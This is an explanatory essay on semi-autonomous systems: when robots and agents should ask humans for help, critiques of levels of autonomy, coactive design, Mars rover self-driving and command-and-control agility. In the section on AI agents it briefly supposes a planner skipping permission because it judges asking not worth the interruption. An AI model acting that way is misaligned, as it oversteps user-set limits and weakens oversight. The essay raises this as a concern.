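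Planning the route and the handovers together would have multiplied the number of states by 387 in Pittsburgh, the smallest test map, and produced a POMDP with about 76,000 states. Wray and colleagues avoided this by assuming that a handover depends on a few conditions, such as the time available and whether the road is straight, and hardly at all on the rest of the trip. They could then solve typical handovers in advance and give the route planner only the probabilities of the three outcomes.

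Wray proves that the resulting car is a strong system. In the last second of a handover, aborting carries no penalty, while running out of time carries a large one, so the best policy always aborts before time runs out. The car then parks and can try again. It never enters a road it cannot drive itself unless a driver is in control, and it eventually reaches its destination if each new attempt has some chance of success. The proof assumes, as Wray and colleagues state in the 2016 paper, that the car can always abort safely by pulling over. That assumption would fail on a narrow bridge or in a tunnel without a hard shoulder.

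They tested the method on road data from ten American cities, running 100 trials in each with start and end addresses that were far apart. The car could drive itself on main roads with a speed limit of 30 or more. According to Wray's dissertation, the car alone could reach the destination in only three of the cities, while the car and driver together reached it in all ten. In Boston, the shared trip took an average of 140 seconds, compared with 136 for the driver alone, and the car drove for 95% of the time it could have. In Chicago, sharing was much slower, at 142 seconds compared with 99. In Seattle, the car never drove, and both trips took 111 seconds. Averaged over the ten cities, sharing added about 8% to the driver's travel time.

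The driver alone also reached every destination, so the tests show more clearly that the car benefits from a driver than that the driver benefits from the car. The driver mainly gained time away from the wheel. The car's failures were largely due to the rule that kept it off minor roads. No real drivers took part, so how quickly people can take over remained an open question. Wray and colleagues connected the handover planner to a simulator with a real car and three large projectors, but left experiments with people to future work.

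### When it pays to ask

For example, a planner might have to decide whether the farm robot should drive through a waterlogged stretch of track or ask the operator to guide it across. Driving through carries a penalty of 1 and a probability q that the robot sinks beyond rescue, a dead end with a penalty of 100. Each request for help carries a penalty of 5, mostly for interrupting the operator, and she answers with probability 0.9. If she doesn't answer, the robot asks again. We assume for now that her help always works.

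The robot needs an average of 1/0.9, or 1.11, requests to get an answer, so the expected cost of asking is 5.56. The expected cost of driving through alone is 1 + 100q, so asking has the lower expected cost when q is above about 4.6%.

| Chance of sinking (q) | Average cost alone | Average cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.10 | 5.56 | Drive through |
| 2% | 3.00 | 5.56 | Drive through |
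| 10% | 11.00 | 5.56 | Ask |

Zilberstein proposes a different rule, under which the planner first protects the live state and only then minimises cost. Under this rule, the robot asks in all three rows, and at any other q above zero, if waiting is safe. One reason for the rule is that a robot in a large environment often has to start moving before it can compute a complete plan. Zilberstein hypothesises that a fairly small partial plan can often cover every danger along the way, even if it does not yet reach the goal.

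The choice between these rules depends on whether a dead end can be given a finite penalty. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, describe somebody who has to fly to a concert at short notice. A private jet would almost certainly arrive on time, but missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection is the rational choice. For climbers on Everest, no finite penalty is large enough for a fatal accident. If death has an infinite penalty and every route carries some risk of it, every route has an infinite average cost, so averages cannot show which route is better. Kolobov and colleagues therefore first maximise the probability of reaching the goal, then choose the lowest-cost policy among those that reach this maximum.

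They also show that the two methods choose the same policy once the penalty for a dead end is high enough. In the farm example with a q of 0.1%, the penalty would have to be above about 4,560. A penalty of 100 may be reasonable for a cheap, replaceable robot, and then Zilberstein's rule is too cautious. Even with a q of one in a million, the rule would make the robot call the operator at every puddle, and she might start ignoring the calls. The rule is much better suited to a Mars rover or a machine carrying people.

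If waiting is dangerous, a robot following Zilberstein's rule no longer asks for help at every q above zero. Suppose the water is rising, and each unanswered request brings a 20% chance that the water carries the robot away. Asking then ends in a dead end about 2.2% of the time, so a robot that puts staying in a live state first should ask only when q is higher than that. For a robot that minimises average cost, the threshold for asking rises from 4.6% to about 6.6%.

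### Can a planner predict its operator?

All these calculations assume that the machine has a usable model of human delay and error. Zilberstein acknowledges that such a model is difficult to build. No complete working model of human thinking exists. People improve with practice, sometimes after very little, and even skilled people make mistakes. They also need time to switch from another task, and how much depends on the task and how tired they are.

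The farm example simplified the operator's behavior by giving every request an independent 90% chance of an answer. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that a person who is asked again will not give a different response, unlike a noisy sensor that is read again, so their robot should do something else if the helper is away. Suppose the farm operator is reachable on nine days out of ten and has her phone off for the whole of the tenth. The robot should then ask only once. If it drives through alone when she doesn't answer, the average cost is 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 100q). As before, this is lower than the cost of driving through immediately if q is above 4.6%, so the first decision is the same. But on the tenth day the robot still faces the full risk of sinking unless it can wait until morning.

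Scerri and colleagues (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, had already planned for unanswered requests. One of their strategies, written H(5)A, gives a decision to the human (H) until time 5, after which the agent (A) takes it back. A strategy can also change the agent's arrangements with its teammates so that a late decision does less damage.

A planner could also learn how its helpers behave. Rosenthal and colleagues tested this in a simulation with five states and two helpers, who were available 70% and 40% of the time. The program initially assumed that neither was ever available, and after 5,000 runs it estimated 67% and 41%. Those estimates are good, but a farm robot that needed help once a day would take more than 13 years to make 5,000 requests, and by then its operator's habits would probably have changed. The method also has trouble when a robot is unsure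 which office it is outside. The robot then cannot be sure which helper failed to respond, so it may underestimate the availability of someone who is always there.

The estimates often don't need to be very accurate. If the farm operator answered only half of the requests instead of 90%, still with an independent chance each time, asking would cost 10 and the threshold would be 9%. A robot still using the 90% figure would choose wrongly only when q was between 4.6% and 9%. If waiting is completely safe and the robot puts the live state first, the answer rate doesn't affect the decision, as long as an answer eventually comes. A strong system's protection against delay therefore depends more on having somewhere safe to wait than on predicting the delay. This favours ground vehicles over aircraft, which cannot simply stop.

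Human error is a harder problem because a safe waiting place does not prevent it. If the operator's guidance sinks the robot 3% of the time, the average cost of asking rises to 8.56 and the threshold for asking rises to about 7.6%. A robot that puts the live state first should ask only if its risk of sinking without help is above 3%. Zilberstein's remedy, overriding dangerous commands, works when the machine has better information about the danger than the person does. But a machine often asks for help because the person can see something it can't detect. If the robot's map shows deep water where the operator can see dry ground, the override would block the correct command.

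Researchers have since modelled people in more detail. In an example from *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), an operator interprets images from a drone's camera. The operator is less accurate when her workload is heavier or her proficiency is lower, and this affects the best flight plan. *When To Seek Help* (2024) treats the operator's trust as a hidden state in a POMDP, with probabilities from a model learned from human behaviour. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) also models how engaged the operator is in a second task. It counts a request from the robot as a good experience for the operator and having to interrupt the robot as a bad one, so asking now can affect how much she trusts it later.

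The systems in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) learn their own competence from human feedback. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot predicts how well it will do alone and with an operator's guidance. The operator's expertise is one of the hidden factors in these predictions, so the robot can in principle learn that one operator's help is more useful than another's.

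The same problem now arises for AI agents. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study agents that lack a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. An agent can search old records, ask the manager, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to 17% for a second search if the first fails, and to 10% for a third if both fail.

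They found that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking earlier, because it can use the waiting time. A robot stuck at a tree does not have this advantage. For several agents that share one person, Wang and colleagues developed a planning method that reduced average costs by 18–31% in 864 synthetic cases, compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The method also had the lowest average cost in a trial with real language-model agents doing purchasing tasks. But their model of the person is simple compared with Zilberstein's list of difficulties. It assumes that the person's availability in each period is independent of the last, that the agents know the probabilities in advance, and that every answer is correct.

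Agents also need to model more than whether a person is available. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using the older rules for transferring control to decide when an agent should act, ask for information, seek permission or return control. Agents would have to model the uncertain results of their tools, the permissions they have, and whether they can reverse an action. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file may have reached a dead end, like a rover with a flat battery. The paper also argues that users should be able to limit an agent's choices without specifying every action, and that the agent should respect those limits even if it could gain more autonomy. A planner that treated asking permission as just another trade-off could decide that it was not worth the interruption.

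## The view that autonomy is a matter of working together

Zilberstein's definition makes semi-autonomy depend on the job as well as the machine. Some researchers go further and argue that autonomy belongs to the whole arrangement of machine, people and job. On this view, nobody can tell whether the farm robot is semi-autonomous by inspecting the robot alone. It may need no help on a clear track but need somebody at the joystick ten minutes later. The strict definition fits this view as long as "semi-autonomous" describes the arrangement and not the robot.

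### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, gave this view official support in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force was looking for ways to use autonomy more in military missions. After reviewing many studies of levels of autonomy that the Department of Defense had funded, the task force recommended that the department stop using such levels.

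One objection was that a level describes a whole vehicle for a whole mission. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people and computers can divide each one differently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had largely met this objection by giving each function its own level.

Separate levels do less to answer the task force's other objection, that military planners had turned the levels into roadmaps, with each level as a milestone. The planners therefore concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected the displays and tools that let an operator check and correct the machine. According to the task force, this led to brittle designs that needed extra staff to fill the gaps, and it reminded commanders that "there are no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

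The task force proposed that designers examine a system in three ways instead. They should consider everyone who might use the autonomy, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of the mission. They should also follow the mission from start to finish, because the best division of work may change along the way. Finally, they should check five trade-offs:

- performing best in expected conditions or adapting to unexpected ones
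- following a plan efficiently or checking thoroughly that it still fits
- centralising decisions or distributing them
- seeing local detail or the wider picture
- serving short-term or long-term goals

The Predator drone shows why the trade-offs matter. It collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The task force estimated that automatic takeoff and landing could save up to 30% of the drone's operating costs. A single level of autonomy for the aircraft would show neither the work added by its longer reach nor the work that more autonomy would have saved elsewhere.

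The task force described autonomy as a continuum, from human control of every decision to delegating many functions under light supervision. It objected to dividing autonomy into fixed steps and to treating the machine separately from its operator. It offered the three-part framework as a starting point and had not tested whether designers who used it built better systems.

### Seven myths

A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, took up the task force's findings and set out seven beliefs that they considered false:

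1. Autonomy is one thing, which a machine has more or less of.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning future machines.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
5. A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to collaborate with people.
6. A more autonomous machine simply replaces or multiplies human effort.
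7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Their argument starts from two everyday meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine can have one without the other, and a single scale of autonomy has no obvious place for such a machine. NASA's engineers micromanaged the early Mars rovers because a mistake would have been so expensive, although the rovers could have done more alone. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. A farm robot that can cross mud safely but must ask for permission is another example. The opposite error, over-trust, gives a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, as when a robot that cannot detect mud is allowed to go anywhere.

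Even a machine with a good balance of ability and freedom can be hard to work with if people cannot tell what it is doing or redirect it when something goes wrong. Designers therefore also have to make capable machines understandable.

The claim that autonomous systems are not autonomous rests on the fact that self-sufficiency depends on conditions. A thermostat manages a living room by itself but would fail outdoors in Antarctica. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on a team, which depends on the rest of the Navy. This fact does not fully support the claim, because although no machine can do everything, one may still do a particular job without help. Antsaklis's definition already ties autonomy to stated goals and uncertainties, and Bradshaw and colleagues themselves accept that minimising human involvement can make sense for some factory jobs.

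Their case against simple substitution is stronger. When engineers automate a subtask, they also change the work that remains. Once the farm robot drives itself, its operator no longer has to steer, but she has to set its goals, monitor its progress and, when it alerts her to a problem, work out where it is and what it has already tried. These tasks take different skills from steering, and the alert may come at a bad time.

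Organisations also tend to use any improvement to demand more, which the engineers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel called the "law of stretched systems". In an example from the Defense Science Board, the military had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, and a single patrol often needed 170 people to support it. Such numbers undermine the promise that autonomy saves labour. Commanders presumably wanted more patrols because the first ones were useful, so these numbers are not evidence that the drones failed.

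### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives engineers a procedure, which these criticisms do not, based on how people and machines depend on each other. A dependence is "hard" if the job cannot go ahead without help, as when the farm robot has no plan for using its arm. It is "soft" if help would only improve the result, as when the operator mentions that it has started to rain, so that the robot can choose the higher track. Johnson and colleagues suggest that managing soft dependences well often separates great teams from good ones.

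The designer first breaks the task into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each requires. The designer then considers the possible ways of sharing each subtask, with one party performing it and the others supporting. A colour shows how well the performer could do the subtask alone: green for reliably, yellow for less than reliably, orange for only in part, and red for not at all. For a supporter, green means that help could make the work more efficient, yellow that it could make the work more reliable, orange that it is necessary, and red that the supporter cannot help.

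The designer then chooses which kinds of support to build and works out what each party needs from the other:

- **Observability:** each can see the relevant parts of the other's condition and knowledge.
- **Predictability:** each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does.

An earlier robot built by Terrence Fong shows why these requirements arise. It could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over them. A person could help only if she could see the obstacle, could count on the robot to ask before it moved, and could change its course with her answer. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

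For the farm robot and the fallen tree, the analysis might look like this:

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can support | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop within reach of the trunk | Robot, reliably | Operator adds little | She sees that the robot has stopped |
| Judge whether the trunk will move | Operator, usually | Robot must supply pictures and can measure the trunk | She can see the trunk and choose the camera angle |
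| Grip the trunk | Operator, less than reliably | Robot can work out which positions the arm can reach | She sees a preview of each movement and can change it |
| Drag the trunk aside | Operator, less than reliably | Robot can brace its wheels and detect tipping | Robot receives the direction of her next pull; she sees its warning and can let go |
| Drive on | Robot, less than reliably | Operator can confirm that the gap is wide enough | Robot shows its path and waits for her answer, which it can act on |

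The fourth row shows that the wheels matter even while only the arm is moving, because a heavy trunk can tip the robot over. The simple rule "the robot drives and the operator controls the arm" overlooks this. The row also shows that the operator and the robot depend on each other. She needs the robot to brace itself, and it can do so properly only if it has information about what she is about to do.

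The last step is to check whether each new feature has disrupted any of the others. Johnson and colleagues learned the value of this check while preparing for the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it automatically, but the replay often failed. The robot could not verify its own grip, and the automation had taken away the operator's chance to do so. The team then had the recording play one step at a time, with a preview, so the operator could spot a problem, but she could only abort and start again. In the final version, she could also change, repeat or skip a step.

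During the five hose runs, half of the 50 recorded sequences needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight. It won the contest with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. The win is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in software and skill.

### Synergy and interference

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021) give a mathematical version of the argument in *Autonomy Reconsidered*. They define a robot's behaviour potential, BP, as the set of all courses of events that its program can produce within a time limit, from any starting point. The courses that reach the goal form its success potential, SP. The ratio of their sizes, |SP|/|BP|, is the robot's "fulfilment", and a low figure means that it often needs help. A thermostat on an adequate air conditioner can have a perfect fulfilment of 1 but has very little behaviour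 potential.

For two separate groups of agents, G and H, synergy is what they can do together that neither can do alone:

Synergy = BP(G ∪ H) \ (BP(G) ∪ BP(H))

The backslash means "leaving out". Interference is the opposite, the set of things a group could do before others joined it but no longer can. Both definitions also work with success potential in place of behaviour potential. If there is no interference and the agents can interact effectively, the group can succeed wherever any member could have succeeded alone, and synergy may let it succeed in other situations too.

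Suppose the farm robot alone would deliver the crates on 90 of 100 possible mornings. On five of the other ten, the operator could deliver them by steering the robot herself. On three more, they would succeed only if she pulled on a trunk while the robot braced its wheels. Together they could then manage 98 mornings, three of them through synergy. But if her commands clashed with the robot's braking and made the delivery fail on four mornings that the robot would have managed alone, the total would fall to 94. That is better than the robot alone, but worse than the 95 they could reach if, each morning, whichever of them was right for the job did all of it.

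The argument proves only that a team can beat an autonomous machine. Whether a given team does depends on the sizes of the two effects. Goodrich and colleagues illustrated both with simulated swarms searching for a goal. In open space, the share of agents that reached the goal rose as the swarm grew from 50 agents to 200. With obstacles, the share fell from about 20% to a few per cent. They attribute the fall to interference, because the obstacles broke up the network that the agents used to share the goal's location. However, the number of obstacles rose in proportion to the swarm, so the larger swarms also faced a more cluttered space.

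An operator who guides a robot increases what it can achieve but has less attention for her own work. Goodrich and colleagues call these effects augmentation and diminishment. If the robot would have managed nearly as well alone, her help may leave the pair worse off overall.

They keep the phrase "level of autonomy" but redefine it. One robot is at a higher level than another only if it succeeds everywhere the other does and somewhere else as well. In a test of three programs for a simulated robot, the weakest reached the goal in only two of 50 trials, but both of the others failed in one of those two. The best program therefore did not have a higher level than the weakest. This result is little use for ranking the programs, but a designer can learn from it that even the weakest might contribute something to a team.

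### Is full autonomy the end point?

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, reaches a similar position from past cases. In MIT News' *Robots and us* (2015), he argues that engineers have repeatedly promised full automation in difficult environments, but the most advanced machines still had a driver or pilot somewhere in the network. Engineers long expected deep-sea vehicles to work alone, but the vehicles became more effective when they could communicate even a little with people. Early plans for Apollo made the astronauts passengers, but in the end they controlled the landings themselves with the computer's help. Airliners have many automated systems, but pilots still manage them and correct their mistakes.

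History provides better evidence that full autonomy is not inevitable than that it will never come. Mindell predicted in 2015 that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several cities, which counts against part of his forecast, although their operators still employ people to advise the cars remotely. Mindell also used Sheridan's scale to praise Apollo for coming close to "the perfect 5". This treats the best design as a point on the scale, which other writers who share his view of autonomy would resist.

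Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the single scale with two, one for automation and one for human control. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody could react in time. A piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman recommends designs that are high on both, such as a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise cuts. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the same framework to AI and gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before any human trader can react.

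Whether machine autonomy and human control can increase together depends on what "control" means. If it means choosing each movement, the trade-off remains, because the person doesn't choose the movements that the machine does. But automation can increase a person's control if that means getting the result they want. The farm operator has more control over the gripper when the robot converts her joystick movements into joint angles than when she has to set every joint herself.

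Members of this camp also disagree about what to call the machine. Johnson and colleagues want robots to behave more like teammates. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or "co-active partners", because designers should keep responsibility with people. Both sides want the operator's display to be clear, so their disagreement matters more for who is responsible for an accident.

### In defence of a short label

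Defenders of levels can reply that the critics mistake a label for a design method. A regulator has to state which cars a rule covers, and cannot put an interdependence table for every manoeuvre into law. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, criticise the driving levels but also quote SAE's explanation that the levels exist for clear communication and are "not a specification". Sheridan, who helped invent levels, wrote in 2018 that they were never meant as a prescription for design.

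Buyers also need a short classification. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, from MIT's AgeLab, reports that consumers are often confused about what vehicle automation can do, and proposes two categories, "driving" and "riding". These are even cruder than SAE's six levels, but they make clear what matters most to the person in the front seat, which is whether they are driving.

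The reply refutes the claim that levels are useless, but it is less convincing as a defence of how people use them. Canellas and Haga argue that Level 2 leaves the driver with whatever the car cannot do, regardless of whether a person can perform the resulting job. Sheridan also cited the US road safety agency's driving categories as an example of levels that do not suit their context. A label that does no harm in a sales brochure can mislead an engineer who treats it as a list of requirements.

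### What this view predicts

The scale view, even with a separate level for each function, implies that two robots with the same levels should respond to trouble in much the same way, but on the relational view they may not. Suppose two farm robots drive themselves and leave the arm to the operator. One displays how far its body is tilting, and the other shows only the view ahead. If the arm is holding a trunk that is caught on a fence, the first operator can see that the robot is starting to tip and can release the trunk. The second may not find out until the robot has tipped over.

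The relational view also predicts that a small amount of human control can matter a great deal. In the hose task, Johnson's team gave 99% of its arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1% by controlling individual joints directly. Without direct joint control, the team would have failed three of its five runs, but a designer who measured only how often the operator used each control might have removed it.

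Finally, more automation could make a team less successful even if the machine does its own part as well as before. The automatic recording for the hose replayed movements that had already worked, but it removed a check by somebody who could see the grip. To test this prediction properly, an experimenter would have to keep the robot's abilities and the division of work the same, and vary only what the operator can see, anticipate and change.

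## Why partial human control could make a system more agile

An operator with a good display and a joystick can save a robot that would otherwise tip over or sink. Supporters of semi-autonomy generalise from cases like this to argue that a system under partial human control is more agile than a machine working alone, because it can keep succeeding through a wider range of changes. But the machine working alone may be automated or fully autonomous, and partial human control often has an advantage over only one of the two.

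### Deciding without waiting for a signal

When an automated machine meets an event its rules don't cover, it has to stop and wait for people to decide what to do. A semi-autonomous machine can often make the decision itself and carry on. This gives it an advantage over automated and remotely controlled machines, and the advantage grows as messages take longer to arrive. It has no such advantage over a fully autonomous machine, which doesn't wait for messages either.

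The New Horizons probe is an extreme case. When it flew past Pluto in July 2015, a signal took about four and a half hours each way, so even if people on Earth had responded instantly to a fault, their command would have reached the probe about nine hours after the fault occurred.

Mars is much closer, but still too far away for people to steer a rover in real time. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California built and operates the Perseverance rover. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the average distance from Earth as 225 million kilometres. A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that far, so a round trip takes about 25. Planners on Earth therefore send the rover a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and let it drive itself between them.

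JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) describes how the rover drives between waypoints. Its navigation software looks up to 15 metres ahead, compares possible routes, checks each wheel separately against the height of the ground, and steers. Earlier rovers could avoid some obstacles on their own, but not clusters of them, and they had to approach rocks and sand pits more slowly.

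The rover's longest drive in one Martian day was 411.7 metres, on June 19, 2025. It took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). At that speed, the rover covers about 39 metres in 25 minutes. An operator's warning about a rock 15 metres ahead would have arrived long after the rover reached it.

*Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres by October 11, 2026, farther than any other vehicle on another world. This took about five and a half years, while the previous record-holder, Opportunity, took almost 15 years to drive nearly as far. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) attributes the faster pace largely to self-driving, which accounted for more than 90% of Perseverance's distance but about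 5% for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit.

The comparison is imperfect because Opportunity ran on solar panels and Perseverance has a nuclear power source. Curiosity, which has nuclear power and a similar body, is a closer match, and it has driven only about 38 kilometres since 2012. But the rovers have also crossed different ground and stopped to study different rocks, so these figures cannot show how much of the extra speed came from self-driving.

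Direct control from Earth worked very well on the Moon, where a signal takes less than three seconds to get there and back. In 1973, drivers steered the Soviet rover Lunokhod 2 for 39 kilometres in less than five months. A farmer with a good radio link may save no signal time by letting the robot decide for itself.

Until February 2026, the Perseverance rover depended on people to work out exactly where it was. It tracked its own movement with cameras, but small errors added up to as much as 35 metres on a long drive. If it might be too close to dangerous ground, it stopped early. Mapping experts then matched its pictures with images from orbit and sent back its position, which could take a day or more. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the rover can now match the images itself in about two minutes and find its position to within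 about 25 centimetres. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, the software found the right location every time.

That upgrade made the rover more agile by taking a job away from people. Delay is therefore a reason to give a machine more decisions, not to keep a person in control. Perseverance's driving isn't strictly semi-autonomous, because its planners set waypoints and limits but don't choose each movement.

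### Adding responses the machine lacks

Partial human control could make a system more agile than a fully autonomous one only if the person can do something the machine cannot. On the farm, the operator can use the joystick to drag the trunk out of the way, a response the robot's planner lacks.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave this idea a mathematical form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety applies to a controller that tries to keep a result steady despite disturbances. Roughly, the controller needs as many possible responses as there are possible disturbances, and "variety" is the number of these possibilities.

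Suppose that 12 kinds of blockage can occur on the farm track and the robot has three responses. Suppose also that any one response leads to a different outcome for each blockage. A particular outcome, such as delivery by eight o'clock, can then appear only once under each response, so three responses can achieve it for three blockages at most. The 12 blockages must lead to at least four different outcomes, however well the robot chooses. In general, with D disturbances, R responses and O outcomes,

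O ≥ D / R

To deliver by eight every time, which means reducing O to one, the robot would need at least 12 responses. An operator who could do nine other useful things with the arm would bring the total to 12.

The assumption that each blockage leads to a different outcome is a strong one. Braking works for trees, animals and parked tractors, and a spacecraft's safe mode covers many faults with a single response. A system needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of event that require different treatment. Even then, a person or the machine must recognise the blockage and choose the right response in time.

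The operator and the robot can produce more variety by acting together than by taking turns. Suppose the robot can brace its wheels in three ways and the operator can pull the trunk in four directions. Taking turns gives them seven responses, while acting at the same time gives them 12 combinations. Many may be useless, but one might be the only way to free the trunk.

The law applies equally to automated and autonomous machines. Engineers can lengthen an automated machine's list of responses, and an autonomous machine can plan new responses from the actions it has. A human operator or a second computer helps either kind of machine only by supplying responses it lacks.

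In *Computational Experimentation to Understand C2 for Teams of Autonomous Systems and People*, Nissen and Place (2014) argue that machines have better consistency, memory, processing power and endurance, while people have better adaptability, innovation and judgment under uncertainty. A team of both could therefore do better than either alone. However, they criticise the usual bias towards people controlling machines. Their list of human strengths is 12 years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

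Planners for the Perseverance rover added information that the rover could not get from its own cameras. In an early 2022 update, NASA explained that the rover's self-driving software was very good at detecting large rocks and steep slopes but did not detect sand, so planners marked sandy areas on its map as places to avoid.

People can also give a rover new responses between drives. After Perseverance met dense boulder fields and steep slopes, its team ran thousands of simulations, as Verma describes. They then raised the rover's tilt limit to 24 degrees and reduced the clearance it needs under its body to 20 centimetres, which let it cross ground that the old limits would have ruled out. But the team did this work on Earth, when there was no particular emergency to handle, so it shows the value of good engineers but provides little evidence about the value of having an operator at the controls.

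The human contribution can shrink as machines improve. For two rover drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, JPL used Anthropic's Claude models to choose the waypoints that people would normally choose. Engineers still checked the route by testing the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, covering more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The case against full autonomy at this step therefore applies only to particular machines, and engineers have to make it again whenever a machine gains a new ability.

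### Changing who decides

A semi-autonomous system can also respond to a surprise by changing who makes the decision. If the robot's plan fails at the tree, the operator can take control of the arm, and if the radio link fails, the robot can drive itself home. This is an advantage over automated and fully autonomous systems, provided that those systems can't get help from a person.

Researchers have studied a similar ability in military organisations, in work on command and control. An approach to command and control sets who may make which decisions, who deals with whom, and who receives what information. In *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, Alberts (2017) proposes measuring an organisation's agility by listing the combinations of mission and circumstances it might face and calculating the share in which it would succeed. Success means meeting a minimum standard of effectiveness and finishing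 in time. An organisation that would succeed in 60 of 80 combinations has an agility of 75%.

The result depends on who draws up the list. A farm robot might score 95% on a list of dry summer mornings and 50% on one that includes floods, so two systems are comparable only if the researcher tests them on the same list. A list can also contain only events that somebody thought of. It can therefore test for truly unexpected events only indirectly at best, for example if an outsider adds situations that the designers have not seen.

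Alberts and Conley (2015), in *Agility C2 Approach Autonomy*, separate two sources of agility. One is the range of situations a single approach can handle, and the other is the ability to recognise which approach suits the situation and switch to it in time. A robot with an excellent operator can handle a wide range of situations, but it has little ability to switch in time if it takes an hour to detect that it needs her.

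They also suggest how the theory could apply to machines. In their account, automation delegates decisions to an agent that works within specified rules, while autonomy delegates them within the commander's broader intent. Giving a robot control of its arm is then the same kind of choice as letting a junior officer order a retreat. The comparison is useful, although today's farm robot may not be able to explain its decisions as a junior officer usually can.

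### What NATO found about having several approaches

A NATO research group called SAS-085 tested these ideas and published its results in *C2 Agility*. The group combined simulation-based experiments with studies of past events, including the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the 2007 cyber attack on Estonia and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. It compared approaches ranging from organisations that barely coordinated to loose networks that shared information and decisions widely.

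The group found no single approach that was best for every situation. The more networked approaches were more agile overall, but less networked ones suited some circumstances better. Having more approaches to choose from also increased agility. According to Alberts, most of this gain came from being able to use a more networked approach, and much less from the number of approaches. Two well-chosen approaches did almost as well as three or more. Alberts suggests that a carefully selected pair may be preferable in practice, since each extra approach adds more transitions to master.

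In the experiments, networked approaches were also better at continuing to work as intended under stress, which may explain their success. That reliability matters because an organisation can drift from one approach to another without noticing. Alberts writes that commanders and their staff usually believe their chosen approach is working as designed, even when the organisation is using a different one.

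A follow-up group worked from 2014 to 2017 and added eight case studies. Its report, NATO's *C2 Agility: Next Steps*, confirmed that organisations need to be agile. It found that they must develop and practise their approaches, and the transitions between them, before a mission starts. It also found that more people understood the theory than had applied it.

All this evidence comes from organisations and simulations, not robots. A headquarters that changes its approach moves authority among people who have been following the same events, perhaps for several days. An operator who takes over a robot's arm may have only a few seconds to understand a scene she has not been watching. The NATO work makes it plausible that two different controllers could be enough for a robot, but it cannot show how often the handover between them would succeed.

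If most of the agility came from a better approach, a robotics team might gain more from improving the machine's own planner than from adding an operator. The findings support a second controller most clearly when it is good at the things the first does badly.

### A hundred situations

An invented example shows how these gains and losses add up. Suppose a farm robot might face 100 situations, all equally likely. Working alone, it can handle 70 of them. An operator steering it by herself can handle 60. They have 40 in common, which leaves the following:

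| Who can handle the situation? | Number of situations |
|---|---|
| Only the machine | 30 |
| Both the machine and the operator | 40 |
| Only the operator | 20 |
| Neither | 10 |

If control always goes to a party that can handle the situation, the system succeeds in 30 + 40 + 20 = 90 situations. By Alberts's measure, the system's agility is 90%, compared with 70% for the machine alone. The machine is better than the operator overall, but the operator is useful because she can handle 20 situations that it cannot.

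Perfect switching is unrealistic. Suppose the robot normally has control, and a handover succeeds in three out of four of the situations where only the operator can help. That gains 15 situations instead of 20. Suppose the robot also hands over when it should have carried on, and this loses three situations that it would have managed alone. The total is then

70 + 15 − 3 = 82

This is still well above the machine's 70 and the operator's 60. In general, if p is the chance that a needed handover succeeds and L is the number of situations lost through needless handovers, the system succeeds in 70 + 20p − L situations. It beats the machine alone only if

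20p > L

If the system loses three situations, more than 15% of handovers have to succeed for it to gain overall. If handovers succeed three times out of four, it can lose up to 14 situations and still gain overall.

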